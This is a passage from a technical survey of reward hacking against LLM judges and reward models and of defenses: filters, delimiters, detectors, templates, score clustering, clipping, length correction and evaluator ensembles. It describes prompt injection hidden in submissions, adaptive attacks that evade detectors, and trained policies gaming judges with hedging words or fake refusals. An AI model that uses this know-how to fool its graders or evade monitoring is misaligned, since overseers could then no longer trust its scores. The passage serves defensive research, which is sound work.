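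The gold judge also scores answers against rubrics. These share no criteria with the training rubrics, which makes them a useful check, but the judge can't penalize faults that they omit. Mahmoud and colleagues found that such omissions can reverse a result. With a strong training judge, judges using rubrics preferred the trained policy, but judges asked for an overall opinion without a rubric preferred the original model, on 78.4% of prompts according to *Checking the Checkers*. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Yang and colleagues did not report overall opinions without a rubric or human ratings, either of which would be a stronger test of whether dropout produces better answers.

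Even taken at face value, the gold scores show that the policy keeps exploiting the judge under dropout. With half the criteria dropped, the largest science policy's gold score fell 16.4 points in about 400 steps, while its reward on the full training rubric averaged nearly 96%. Stopping the undefended run near step 200 would have kept a gold score of 67.5%, about 14 points higher than the dropout policy's score at step 600. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't measure the gold score often enough to know when to stop.

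## Protective prompts and input filters for LLM judges

A judge receives its instructions and the answer as one text, so whoever writes the answer can include text meant to influence the judge directly. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Policies seldom do it by chance, and the one Lyu and colleagues trained almost never did before they seeded it with bad answers. But people do it deliberately, and some have hidden such text in scientific papers, hoping for a better review from an AI system.

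The risk from hidden instructions depends heavily on the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), 12 models with no defense in place reviewed 898 machine learning papers with and without one fixed hidden instruction. With the instruction, Gemini-3-Flash gave higher scores to 76% of the papers it had first scored below 8 out of 10, compared with 9.5% for GPT-5.4.

There is still little research on protecting judges. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their survey of judge security and selected 45. Their taxonomy has five categories, including attacks on judges, attacks that use judges as tools, and defenses that use judges to detect threats elsewhere. None of the five covers methods that protect the judge itself.

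### What the author and the defender control

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* introduces RobustJudge, a test suite for attacks on judges and defenses against them. In its setting, the attacker is the submission's author and controls only the submission. The attacker can't change the judge's instructions or weights, or see competing answers. Some attackers get no feedback, some see their scores and can revise, and a few have the judge's weights. The defender controls the judge's prompt, any processing of the submission, and whether to refuse to grade it. Encryption and digital signatures don't help, because the harmful text does come from the submission's author.

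The defender also has to protect the judge's instructions. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) compared attackers who could write only the text being judged with attackers who could also alter the instructions. Their strongest attack succeeded 53% of the time without access to the instructions and 69% with it.

Limiting the number of graded attempts makes it harder to improve an attack by trial and error, but an author can practice on a different model. In *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), AI reviewers rated papers from 1 to 10. Hidden text developed against GPT-5 raised DeepSeek-Chat's ratings by 2.7 points, nearly as much as the 2.9-point increase from text developed against DeepSeek-Chat itself.

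### How the defenses work

A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure how surprising a text is. The model reads the text token by token and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of $N$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. A perplexity filter rejects answers whose perplexity is above a threshold, which catches strings of near-random characters.

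A short burst of strange text barely changes the perplexity of a long answer. If 480 tokens have a perplexity of 20 and another 20 tokens have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole answer has a perplexity of only 25. A windowed filter measures short stretches separately, and a 32-token window that contains all the strange tokens has a perplexity of about 630.

Neither version of the perplexity filter catches a fluent attack. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a windowed filter with its threshold set at the highest perplexity found in GPT-4's answers, so that the filter would reject none of them. A single prepared answer, submitted for every question, stayed below the threshold and had a length-adjusted win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

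A second model can serve as a detector, checking each submission for attempts to manipulate the grading before the judge reads it. If it finds one, the program refuses the submission or removes the suspicious passage. Simple keyword filters need less computation, but *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) describes maintaining them for every language as impractical.

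Other defenses change only the judge's prompt. The prompt can put markers, called delimiters, around the submission and tell the judge to treat everything between them as material to grade. An attacker who knows a fixed marker can imitate it, so some systems vary the format to make it unpredictable, according to the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026). The prompt can also repeat the grading instructions after the submission, which is called sandwiching, or warn the judge in advance that the submission may contain instructions it should ignore.

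Re-tokenization splits the submission into different tokens from those the judge would normally receive. For example, it might break a common word into three fragments. Attacks tuned to an exact token sequence may then fail. Like smoothing, this relies on exploits being more fragile than good answers. It also requires control over how the judge's input is tokenized, which an API that accepts only text doesn't provide.

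StruQ (structured queries) is often listed among these defenses, but the original method fine-tunes the model to follow instructions in one channel and ignore any in another. RobustJudge tests an adaptation that keeps the weights fixed, formats the two channels differently and removes reserved markers from the submission. Results for this adaptation are weak evidence of how well the fine-tuned original works, which is among the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke.

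Turning each page into an image before the judge reads it is a more direct defense against text that people can't see. Zhou and colleagues point out that a system that does this would not pick up white text on a white background. The judge would then see the same text that people see, but visible text could still manipulate it.

### Eight defenses under fixed attacks

RobustJudge measures how 13 judge models respond to 15 attacks across eight tasks: text translation and summarization; code translation, summarization and generation; and questions on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. For each item, a small model writes a deliberately poor answer, and the researchers check that it is poor. RobustJudge applies the attacks to these answers.

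When a judge grades an answer alone, an attack succeeds if the score rises even slightly more than the answer's measured quality does. When a judge compares a poor answer with a good reference answer, an attack succeeds if the judge fails to choose the reference. The most effective attack succeeded 95% of the time with single grades and 51% of the time with comparisons.

The researchers compared eight defenses on translation, averaging over six language directions. The first row of the table follows from the reductions they report.

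| Defense | Attacks that still succeed | Ordinary use preserved | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% | None |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two perplexity calculations |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7% | 40.0% | One calculation per window, plus one |
| LLM detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | One model call |
| Re-tokenization | 16.8% | 29.7% | No extra call |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% | No extra call |
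| Repeated instructions | 63.8% | 92.2% | No extra call |
| Warning to the judge | 61.8% | 93.0% | No extra call |
| StruQ adaptation | 59.8% (66.3% without it) | 84.1% | No extra call |

For the perplexity filters and the detector, the third column is the share of honest answers that they let through. For the other defenses, it reflects how closely the judge's scores for honest answers match its scores without the defense. It doesn't directly show whether the changed scores are less accurate.

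Re-tokenization stopped the most attacks but also changed honest grades the most. Part of its protection may come from the judge understanding all text less well, including the attack. Delimiters, repeated instructions and warnings left honest grades mostly intact. Slightly more attacks succeeded with these three defenses than without them, but the differences were small compared with the variation between languages. The three were almost useless here, even against attacks that weren't adapted to them.

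The researchers conclude that no defense is best on every measure, but that the LLM detector offers the best balance. Their combined measure averages the share of attacks that still succeed and the share of ordinary use lost, so lower is better. The detector scores 30.3%, the lowest of the eight defenses, but the same calculation gives 29.9% for a judge with no defense.

This equal weighting would suit a contest in which half the submissions contain attacks, but most contests have far fewer. If 10 of 1,000 submissions contain an attack, about six succeed without a defense and about three with the detector, which also flags 330 honest submissions. Refusing a grade to about 100 honest authors for each attack stopped is rarely acceptable. Sending flagged submissions to a human reviewer may be acceptable if a successful attack would be very harmful. The detector's false alarm rate also varied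 widely between languages, so developers would have to measure it on their own material.

False alarms are costly in training too, since over-rejection makes GRPO reinforce any missed exploit more strongly.

The defense results may not carry over to other tasks. Without a defense, attacks won an average of 35% of comparisons in translation, 70% in text summarization and 74% in code summarization, across three attacks and four judges. For logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, the averages were between 28% and 31%.

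A more capable judge isn't necessarily safer. In a test of ten judges against seven attacks, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 83% of the time, but raised its scores by only about 1.2 points out of 10 after adjusting for quality. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, did worse, at 92% and 2.6 points. So a judge can grade a policy's ordinary answers reliably and still be easy for an attacker to influence.

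### How much the judge's template matters

The wording of the grading prompt can matter more than any protective sentence added to it. On translation, with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, one attack won 7% of comparisons under a basic template, 73% under a template from Google's Vertex service, and none under the Arena-Hard template. But the Arena-Hard template was the worst choice for Mistral-7B, and the same attack won 96% of comparisons there.

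Rotating evenly among the three templates would give this attack an average success rate of 27% against Llama-3.1-8B, far below the rate for the most vulnerable template but above the rates for the other two.

The RobustJudge researchers also searched for a more robust template. They divided templates into six parts, including the judge's role, the grading criteria and the output format. Starting from the Arena-Hard template, they replaced one part at a time to find versions that lowered the success rate of a single attack. They ran this search with one judge, OpenChat-3.5, on Chinese-to-English translation, then tested the resulting template on other judges, attacks and languages. The table shows the average success rate of three attacks.

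| Judge | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template | Optimized template |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.4% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.7% | 44.3% | 17.5% |

The optimized template helped two judges considerably, but it left OpenChat-3.5, the judge the researchers had tuned it for, more vulnerable on average than either of the other templates in the table did. Developers should therefore test a template on the exact judge, languages and task they will use it with.

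Keeping the template secret offers little protection. In one experiment, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* assumed that a benchmark's operator publishes only reworded versions of the template. An attack developed using only four such versions had a length-adjusted win rate of 92.1% under the real template, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

RobustJudge leaves testing against attackers who know about the defense to future work, so its defense table gives best-case figures, measured against attackers who ignore the defense. In a single case study of a commercial judge run by Alibaba Cloud, fixed attacks barely changed the scores, but an attack tailored using the service's own feedback raised them substantially. Three other studies report results for both fixed and tailored attacks.

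Zhou and colleagues tested a defense on 100 conference papers, using a single prompt that told DeepSeek-Chat to look for manipulation and then rate the paper. The average rating was 7.06 without hidden text. A fixed attack raised it to 10.00, and the defense lowered it to 7.27 by detecting the attack in 99 papers.

Errors in both directions partly cancel out in the average. The model still rated 25 papers more than 1.5 points too high. It rated 17 more than 1.5 points too low, perhaps because it penalized papers in which it had found an attack. Zhou and colleagues then split the work into two calls, one to find and remove the hidden text and another to rate the cleaned paper. With this change, only three ratings were more than 1.5 points too high and none were more than 1.5 points too low, but the detector caught 97 attacks instead of 99.

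Next, they had a language model write new hidden text for each paper, with instructions to avoid detection. The single-prompt defense caught only 24 of these 100 attacks, and the average rating rose by 1.05 points to 8.11. The gain was 2.94 points without a defense, so the attacker had to weaken its attacks to avoid detection. But the attacking model wrote each text in one attempt, without learning from failures, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better. The researchers did not repeat this test on the two-call version.

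Maloyan and Namiot measured how often attacks evade a perplexity filter, a keyword filter and a small trained classifier. They used three fixed attacks and one that a search program improved over many attempts. A fifth of the search's objective rewarded avoiding detection, as estimated from perplexity and keywords. The improved attack was therefore only partly adapted to the perplexity and keyword filters, and not at all to the classifier.

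Delimiters and repeated instructions did much worse when Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools.

| Defense and measure | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and rating in one prompt: attacks caught (Zhou and colleagues) | 99% | 24% |
| Perplexity filter: attacks that evade it (Maloyan and Namiot) | 38–53% | 58% |
| Keyword filter: attacks that evade it (Maloyan and Namiot) | 32–58% | 64% |
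| Classifier: attacks that evade it (Maloyan and Namiot) | 40–61% | 68% |
| All three filters: attacks that evade them (Maloyan and Namiot) | 19–36% | 42% |
| Delimiters or repeated instructions, for agents: attacks that succeed (Nasr and colleagues) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |

The adaptive attack did better than the fixed one in every row. The gap is smallest for the filters that Maloyan and Namiot tested, partly because these already missed many fixed attacks. Their metrics don't include the share of honest answers that the filters reject, so the 42% for the combined filters may have come with many false alarms.

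Maloyan's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, adapts the search-based figures from the April 2025 paper, which Maloyan co-wrote, but relabels them as success rates and gives wider error margins. They can therefore be mistaken for new measurements of attack success. In the original paper, they are the share of attacks that a filter fails to flag, and an unflagged attack can still fail to sway the judge. With no filter, the search-based attack succeeded 59% of the time on average across the five judges, so reading the classifier's 68% as a success rate would mean that adding the classifier made judges easier to fool. If evading the combined filters and swaying the judge were independent, the 42% evasion rate would mean about 25% success. They probably aren't independent, because the same search optimized for both.

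Against fixed attacks, delimiters and repeated instructions worked very well for agents but failed for the judges in RobustJudge. One likely reason is that an attack on an agent asks for an unrelated action, which clear marking can help the model recognize as foreign. An attack on a judge concerns the grade, which the judge is supposed to produce anyway, and the judge can't ignore the submission because it has to read it closely.

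### Manipulation without instructions

Detectors and delimiters are designed mainly for attacks that use instructions. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that they largely miss false claims, which the model is meant to believe rather than obey. The study of relevance judgments similarly found that when an author padded a passage with words from a search query to make it look relevant, LLM detectors generally did not treat this as an attack. False claims don't always work, though. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

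A policy in training could learn to exploit this gap. The policy of Liu and colleagues won comparisons with fluent refusals, which a perplexity filter would probably accept. A detector might flag the favorable assessment attached to these refusals, but training on the filtered score would then favor versions that still influence the judge without being flagged.

None of the studies of judge defenses trained a policy against a filtered judge, so the nearest evidence comes from jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues used GRPO to train an attacking model against RPO, a protective prompt optimized to block harmful requests, and the attacks succeeded 98% of the time. Across the protective prompts they tested, they found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defense, so the attacker didn't have to switch to a different kind.

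A developer can still use a detector during training without adding its verdict to the reward. If the program only records the flags, avoiding them doesn't increase the policy's reward, and a rising share of flagged answers can be a sign that exploitation has begun. Recording flags doesn't defend the judge, so this helps only if someone responds by stopping the run or changing the judge.

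## Rounding, clipping and capping the score

A developer can also round the score, limit its range or subtract the part that a known bias explains, without changing the answer or the prompt. These methods need little extra computation. Most are meant for reward models, whose scores can take any value.

### Equally good answers with different scores

Suppose a reward model gives wrong answers between 0 and 4 points and correct answers between 6 and 10. It ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, so it gets full marks on a standard test that checks whether it scores the better answer in each pair higher. But it may give 10 points to a correct answer that says "possibly" and 6 to an equally good one that doesn't.

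*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this oversensitivity. In one example, the prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, which is higher than the score for Farah's correct answer.

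They replace the usual accuracy figure with two measures that treat any difference in score up to a tolerance $\epsilon$ as a tie.

- Discriminative ability is the chance that a better answer scores higher than a worse one by more than $\epsilon$.
- Specificity is the chance that two equally good answers score within $\epsilon$ of each other. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Then

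$$\text{discriminative ability} = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \epsilon(2 - \epsilon)$$

With a tolerance of zero, discriminative ability is perfect and specificity is zero. No choice of tolerance raises the average of the two above 5/6, but a single cutoff at 0.5 makes both perfect. If the errors are bell-shaped, the scores of correct and wrong answers overlap, so the cutoff misclassifies some answers. When the standard deviation of the error is half the gap between correct and wrong answers, the cutoff gives 71% discriminative ability and 73% specificity, compared with 76% and 52% for the unrounded score with a tolerance of half the gap.

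Reinforcement learning can exploit these errors because they are systematic across answers. If "possibly" adds points on most prompts, a policy can learn to write it, which is often easier than learning to be correct. GRPO makes the problem worse by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Two answers that score 2.00 and 2.01 get advantages of −1 and +1, just as if they had scored 2 and 20. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists this among GRPO's distortions and notes that Dr.GRPO, which skips the division, has noisier updates. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) considers two wrong answers whose rewards differ only because one is shorter. With two answers, the shorter one's advantage stays at 1 as the lengths converge, rather than growing without limit as the paper's proof claims. This still pushes the policy toward the shorter wrong answer as strongly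 as a large difference in reward would.

### Grouping scores that are too close to separate

Viswanathan and colleagues give the same reward to answers whose scores are probably close. For each group of answers, their program does the following:

1. It scores each answer four times with Monte Carlo dropout, switching off a random 2% of the reward model's units each time. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the four scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
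2. For each pair of answers, it calculates the probability that their scores differ by less than a set width $\Delta$.
3. It merges answers into clusters, on the condition that this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in a cluster.
4. It ranks the clusters by their mean scores and gives them whole-number rewards in that order.

If two scores differ by $d$, the probability in the second step is

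$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta - d}{s}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta - d}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

In this example, answers A, B and C are correct and equally good, and D is wrong. A also contains the word "possibly". Each $\sigma$ is 0.6, $\Delta$ is 2 and the threshold is 80%.

| Answer | Score | Advantage from the score | Clustered reward | Advantage from the clustered reward |
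|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.58 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.58 |
| C | 2.1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.58 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.69 | 0 | −1.73 |

The scores of A and C have a 90% chance of being within 2 points of each other, so they can share a cluster. For C and D, the chance is 10%. Without clustering, A gets nearly three times the advantage of C, so training rewards the word "possibly" as well as correctness.

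The difference is larger once the policy has learned to answer correctly. If a fourth good answer with a score of 2.5 replaces D, the unrounded scores give A an advantage of 1.54 and C an advantage of −1.23, entirely because of style. With clustering, all four answers get the same reward, so the group has no effect on training.

### Measurements on fixed answers

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the method on a part of the RewardBench 2 benchmark where questions have several correct answers. They treated each question's correct answers as equally good and its wrong answers as equally bad, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread in scores.

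| Reward model | Discriminative ability, before and after | Specificity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

The average of the two measures rose for every model, but GRM's accuracy on the benchmark's own measure fell from 83% to 35%. That measure requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one, so one cluster that mixes correct and wrong answers is enough to fail a question.

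Simply averaging the scores from the dropout passes barely changed the results for three of the models and lowered GRM's specificity to 32.0%. An average is still a continuous number, so equally good answers still get different scores.

The uncertainty estimate's contribution is less clear. Reward models are usually trained without dropout, so switching off units gives only a rough estimate of their uncertainty. Using three, eight or twelve passes instead of four made almost no difference with Skywork V1. That comparison also lists a specificity of 43.6% for the standard four passes, while the main results list 52.5%, so the gain for this model is uncertain. If $\sigma$ is small compared with $\Delta$, the method mostly merges answers whose scores are within $\Delta$ of each other, and the choice of $\Delta$ matters most. The researchers set $\Delta$ for each reward model using 13 handwritten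 prompts.

### Training on clustered rewards

To test whether clustering resists an optimizer, Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of answers with a planted bias. In most pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other did not. In the rest, the answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". These hedging pairs made up 10% of the data for one reward model and 20% for another.

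With unrounded scores, policies first got better at following instructions and then got worse. The decline was mild with 10% hedging pairs and severe with 20%. In one 20% run, the policy's answer to a riddle was soon full of "possibly". With clustered rewards, the policy still hedged somewhat but kept its ability to follow instructions. A program checked whether the policy followed the instructions, so the gold score doesn't depend on another model's scores. This is good evidence that clustering can limit one modest bias during training. But the experiment planted only one bias, so it can't show whether the policy would have moved to a different exploit.

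The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on each of the four ordinary reward models, using two strengths of the penalty for drifting from the original policy. They ran each setting three times and tested the policies on instruction-following and two sets of math problems, which gave 24 comparisons. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in ten of them, and the researchers count the other 14 as ties.

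Some of those ties include large differences in average score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, policies trained on Skywork V2 with the stronger penalty averaged 51.6% without clustering and 33.4% with it. One clustered run had collapsed and was answering the examples in the prompt instead of the question. That raised the standard deviation to 28 points, so the 18-point loss counts as a tie. Runs without clustering collapsed more often. With ArmoRM and the stronger penalty, policies averaged 20.8% on MATH without clustering and 45.1% with it. The model scored 47.2% before this training, so clustering prevented most of the damage, but training still lowered the score.

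Ten gains and no losses would be unlikely if clustering had no effect, even though the three tests are not independent because they share the same policies. Training with clustering took only about 15% longer, as throughput fell from 64 prompts per minute to 56.

### Clipping the extremes

Clipping sets any score above an upper limit to that limit, and any score below a lower limit to that limit. It removes large differences and keeps small ones, which is nearly the reverse of clustering.

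In the planted-bias experiment, clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20% hedging pairs. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that clipping may sacrifice the main goal when the exploit carries more weight. The four answers above show one way this can happen. If the lower limit is 2.0, clipping raises the score of the wrong answer D from −1.0 to 2.0, just below C. GRPO then gives advantages of 1.60 to A, −0.71 to C and −0.96 to D. Training now discourages the correct answer C almost as strongly as the wrong answer D, and most of the reward comes from including the word "possibly".

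Whether the limits stay fixed also matters. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced exploitation, and lower ceilings helped more. But when they clipped scores to within one standard deviation of the running mean, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against the model it started from was 0%, no better than the 0.1% without any defense. This probably failed because the running mean rises as the policy finds exploits, which raises the ceiling too.

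Their own method, called Preference as Reward, flattens the score gradually. It replaces each answer's score with its probability of beating one or more reference answers from the starting policy, calculated with the formula used to train reward models. An answer 4 points above the reference gets 0.98, and one 8 points above gets 0.9997. An exploit that lifts an answer from 4 to 8 points above the reference therefore raises its reward by less than 0.02. The policy trained this way had a win rate of 70.8%.

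In further PPO runs with four base models, training on the unshaped score led to exploitation or collapse in three, and training on the flattened score prevented this. The fourth was stable with either score. Fu and colleagues found that flattening the score did little to improve a run's best checkpoint, so the main benefit is that quality stays high for longer. The win rates are based on language models' judgments. Two of the authors checked 200 examples and agreed with the judge on about 75% of them.

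The effect was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works largely by keeping the critic stable, since GRPO has no critic. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be another reason. Suppose four answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. Their flattened rewards all fall between 0.993 and 1, but GRPO rescales them to advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. A hard ceiling at 5 points would make the four rewards equal and every advantage zero, which gradual flattening can't do.

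### Caps during guided decoding

Guided decoding uses a reward model to steer a policy as it writes, without training it. At each step, a program multiplies each candidate token's reward by a number called the reward strength, adds the result to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, they can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most $e^{B \times \text{strength}}$. At a strength of 1, the maximum factor is about 7 when $B$ is 2 and 148 when $B$ is 5, so a lower cap keeps the text closer to what the policy would have written without the reward.

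Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested reward caps with Qwen3-8B in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. Without a cap, raising the guidance strength increased the average reward, but GPT-4 rated the guided answers at least as good as unguided ones less than 40% of the time. Capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the average reward and improved GPT-4's ratings. With the cap at 2, they saw no exploitation even at higher strengths.

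A cap also erases real differences, since a cap of 5 makes candidates that score 6 and 9 equal even if the second is better. In another test, capping lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96 with one decoding method and raised it slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29, with another. Wang and colleagues got 3.37 and 3.40 with a soft threshold set separately for each prompt. These averages come from the reward model that guided the decoding, so on their own they are weak evidence of better answers. GPT-4 rated the soft-threshold answers better than or tied with the ordinary guided ones in about 67% of comparisons, but the share of outright wins is lower because that figure includes ties.

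### Correcting for length

If a developer knows which feature inflates the score, a program can estimate that feature's effect and subtract it. The best-developed version corrects for length. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. For each answer, their program estimates the average score at that length from a batch of scored answers, giving most weight to those of similar length. It then subtracts this average from the answer's score.

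Suppose a 300-word answer scores 2.0 and a 900-word answer scores 2.6. If answers of those lengths average 1.5 and 2.5, subtracting those averages leaves 0.5 and 0.1, so the shorter answer ranks higher. The correction needs no new labels and took 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor. It assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If longer answers in the batch are better, it also removes some of the score they earned for quality.

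Combined with a simple per-character penalty, the correction raised the average RewardBench score across 33 reward models by 3.11 points, though a few models got worse, by about one point at most. Applied alone, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02. It also worked beyond reward models, on GPT-4's pairwise verdicts.

Huang and colleagues then used corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt and trained policies to prefer the best. Length-adjusted win rates were about 9.5 points higher for Llama-3-8B and 7 points higher for Gemma-2-9B than after training with uncorrected scores. But the policies generated all the answers before training, and the program scored them only once. Because the policies' new answers were not scored during training, the experiment does not test whether they would have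 found another exploit.

A length correction has to match the bias of the reward model it is applied to. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer reward models penalize long answers, apparently because their developers had tried to remove earlier models' preference for them. On grade-school math, these models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A fixed penalty per character would make that worse, whereas an estimated curve can slope either way. Fein and colleagues also point out that a correction fitted to many prompts at once may not work for best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same prompt. For example, length might have little effect on scores across the whole batch but a large effect on one kind of question.

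Their alternative acts inside the frozen model. They average its internal activations over long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct answers, and remove the resulting direction $p$ from the activations $h$ of every new answer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced the bias in either direction without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It also reduced the bias against hedging that they found in all five models tested, which is the opposite of the bias that Viswanathan and colleagues had planted. It did not work well for flattery or for a preference for particular language models' styles. They warn that these biases are hard to separate from real quality and from one another, so removing a single direction may redirect the bias instead of removing it. *SteerRM* (2026) similarly suppresses internal features linked to formatting, and it raised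 accuracy on the hard part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, by 7.3 points on average.

### Exploits that cross a threshold

Rounding removes some small differences between scores and enlarges others. Suppose a program rounds scores to fixed steps of 2 points, and a stock phrase adds 0.3 points before rounding. Most answers stay on the same step, but if scores are spread evenly, 15% cross a boundary and gain 2 points. The average gain is still 0.3 points, so over many answers the policy has the same incentive to use the phrase as before. Clustering does better because it tends to put the boundaries in gaps between scores, but where there is no gap, it has to separate answers that are nearly equal.

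A large exploit can move an answer into a higher cluster wherever the boundary lies. Suppose an exploit adds 4 points to one of the four answers in the earlier example. If the wrong answer D uses it, D rises to 3.0 and joins the correct answers in the top cluster. If A uses it, A rises to 7.0 and forms a new cluster above B and C. The clustered rewards for A, B, C and D are then 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update therefore strongly reinforces the exploit, and the policy learns nothing from B and C, the correct answers that don't use it.

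A fixed ceiling prevents A from scoring above the other correct answers, but it does not stop D from scoring as high as they do. Accept-or-reject verdicts, the coarsest possible scores, have the same weakness. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited judges that gave only these verdicts.

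## Combining several evaluators

Rounding or capping one evaluator's score can't block an exploit that fools that evaluator completely. A second evaluator with different flaws may give a low score to an answer that exploits the first. Researchers call a group of evaluators that score the same answer an ensemble or, when the members are LLM judges, a panel.

The rules for combining scores also apply to several scores from one evaluator, such as those it gives under different prompts, on different parts of a rubric or with dropout. Those scores come from the same weights, so they probably share more errors than scores from separate models do.

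### Five rules and what they assume

- The mean works well if the evaluators' errors are independent and are too high as often as too low, because they then tend to cancel.
- The minimum takes the lowest score. It blocks an exploit as long as at least one evaluator isn't fooled.
- A penalized mean subtracts a multiple of the spread, measured by the standard deviation or variance of the scores. It assumes that evaluators disagree about answers that exploit some of them.
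- The median takes the middle score. It assumes that fewer than half of the evaluators are badly wrong.
- The geometric median extends the median to judges that rate several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. Each judge's ratings form a point, and the rule finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With one rating per judge, it is the same as the ordinary median.

In the following example, evaluators A, B and C score one good answer and two bad ones. The last column shows the mean minus one standard deviation.

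| Answer | A | B | C | Mean | Minimum | Median | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Exploit of A only | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Exploit of all three | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

The exploit of A beats the good answer only under the mean, while the shared exploit beats it under all four rules. Optimizing the minimum therefore pushes a model strongly toward the shared exploit but not toward the exploit of A. The invented refusals that Liu and colleagues observed are close to a real case of a shared exploit, since the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all graded them highly.

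Taking the minimum also means that one evaluator's low score is enough to reject a good answer. If three accept-or-reject judges each wrongly reject 10% of good answers, and their errors are independent, a rule that requires all three to accept will reject about 27% of good answers.

The minimum and the median also require comparable scales. If B scores every answer 3 points lower than the others, the minimum is nearly always B's score, and A and C have almost no influence. A constant offset does no harm when GRPO uses the mean. For the other rules, the program can first subtract each evaluator's average over the group, and also divide by its standard deviation if the spread of scores differs between evaluators.

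### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose each of $k$ evaluators makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding evaluators shrinks only the second term. With $\rho = 0.6$ and $k = 5$, the variance is $\sigma^2(0.6 + 0.08)$, or $0.68\sigma^2$, compared with $0.2\sigma^2$ for five independent evaluators. Even an unlimited number of evaluators with a correlation of 0.6 would leave a variance of $0.6\sigma^2$. The five correlated evaluators therefore reduce variance as much as about 1.5 independent ones would (1/0.68), and adding more could not raise that equivalent above about 1.7 (1/0.6).

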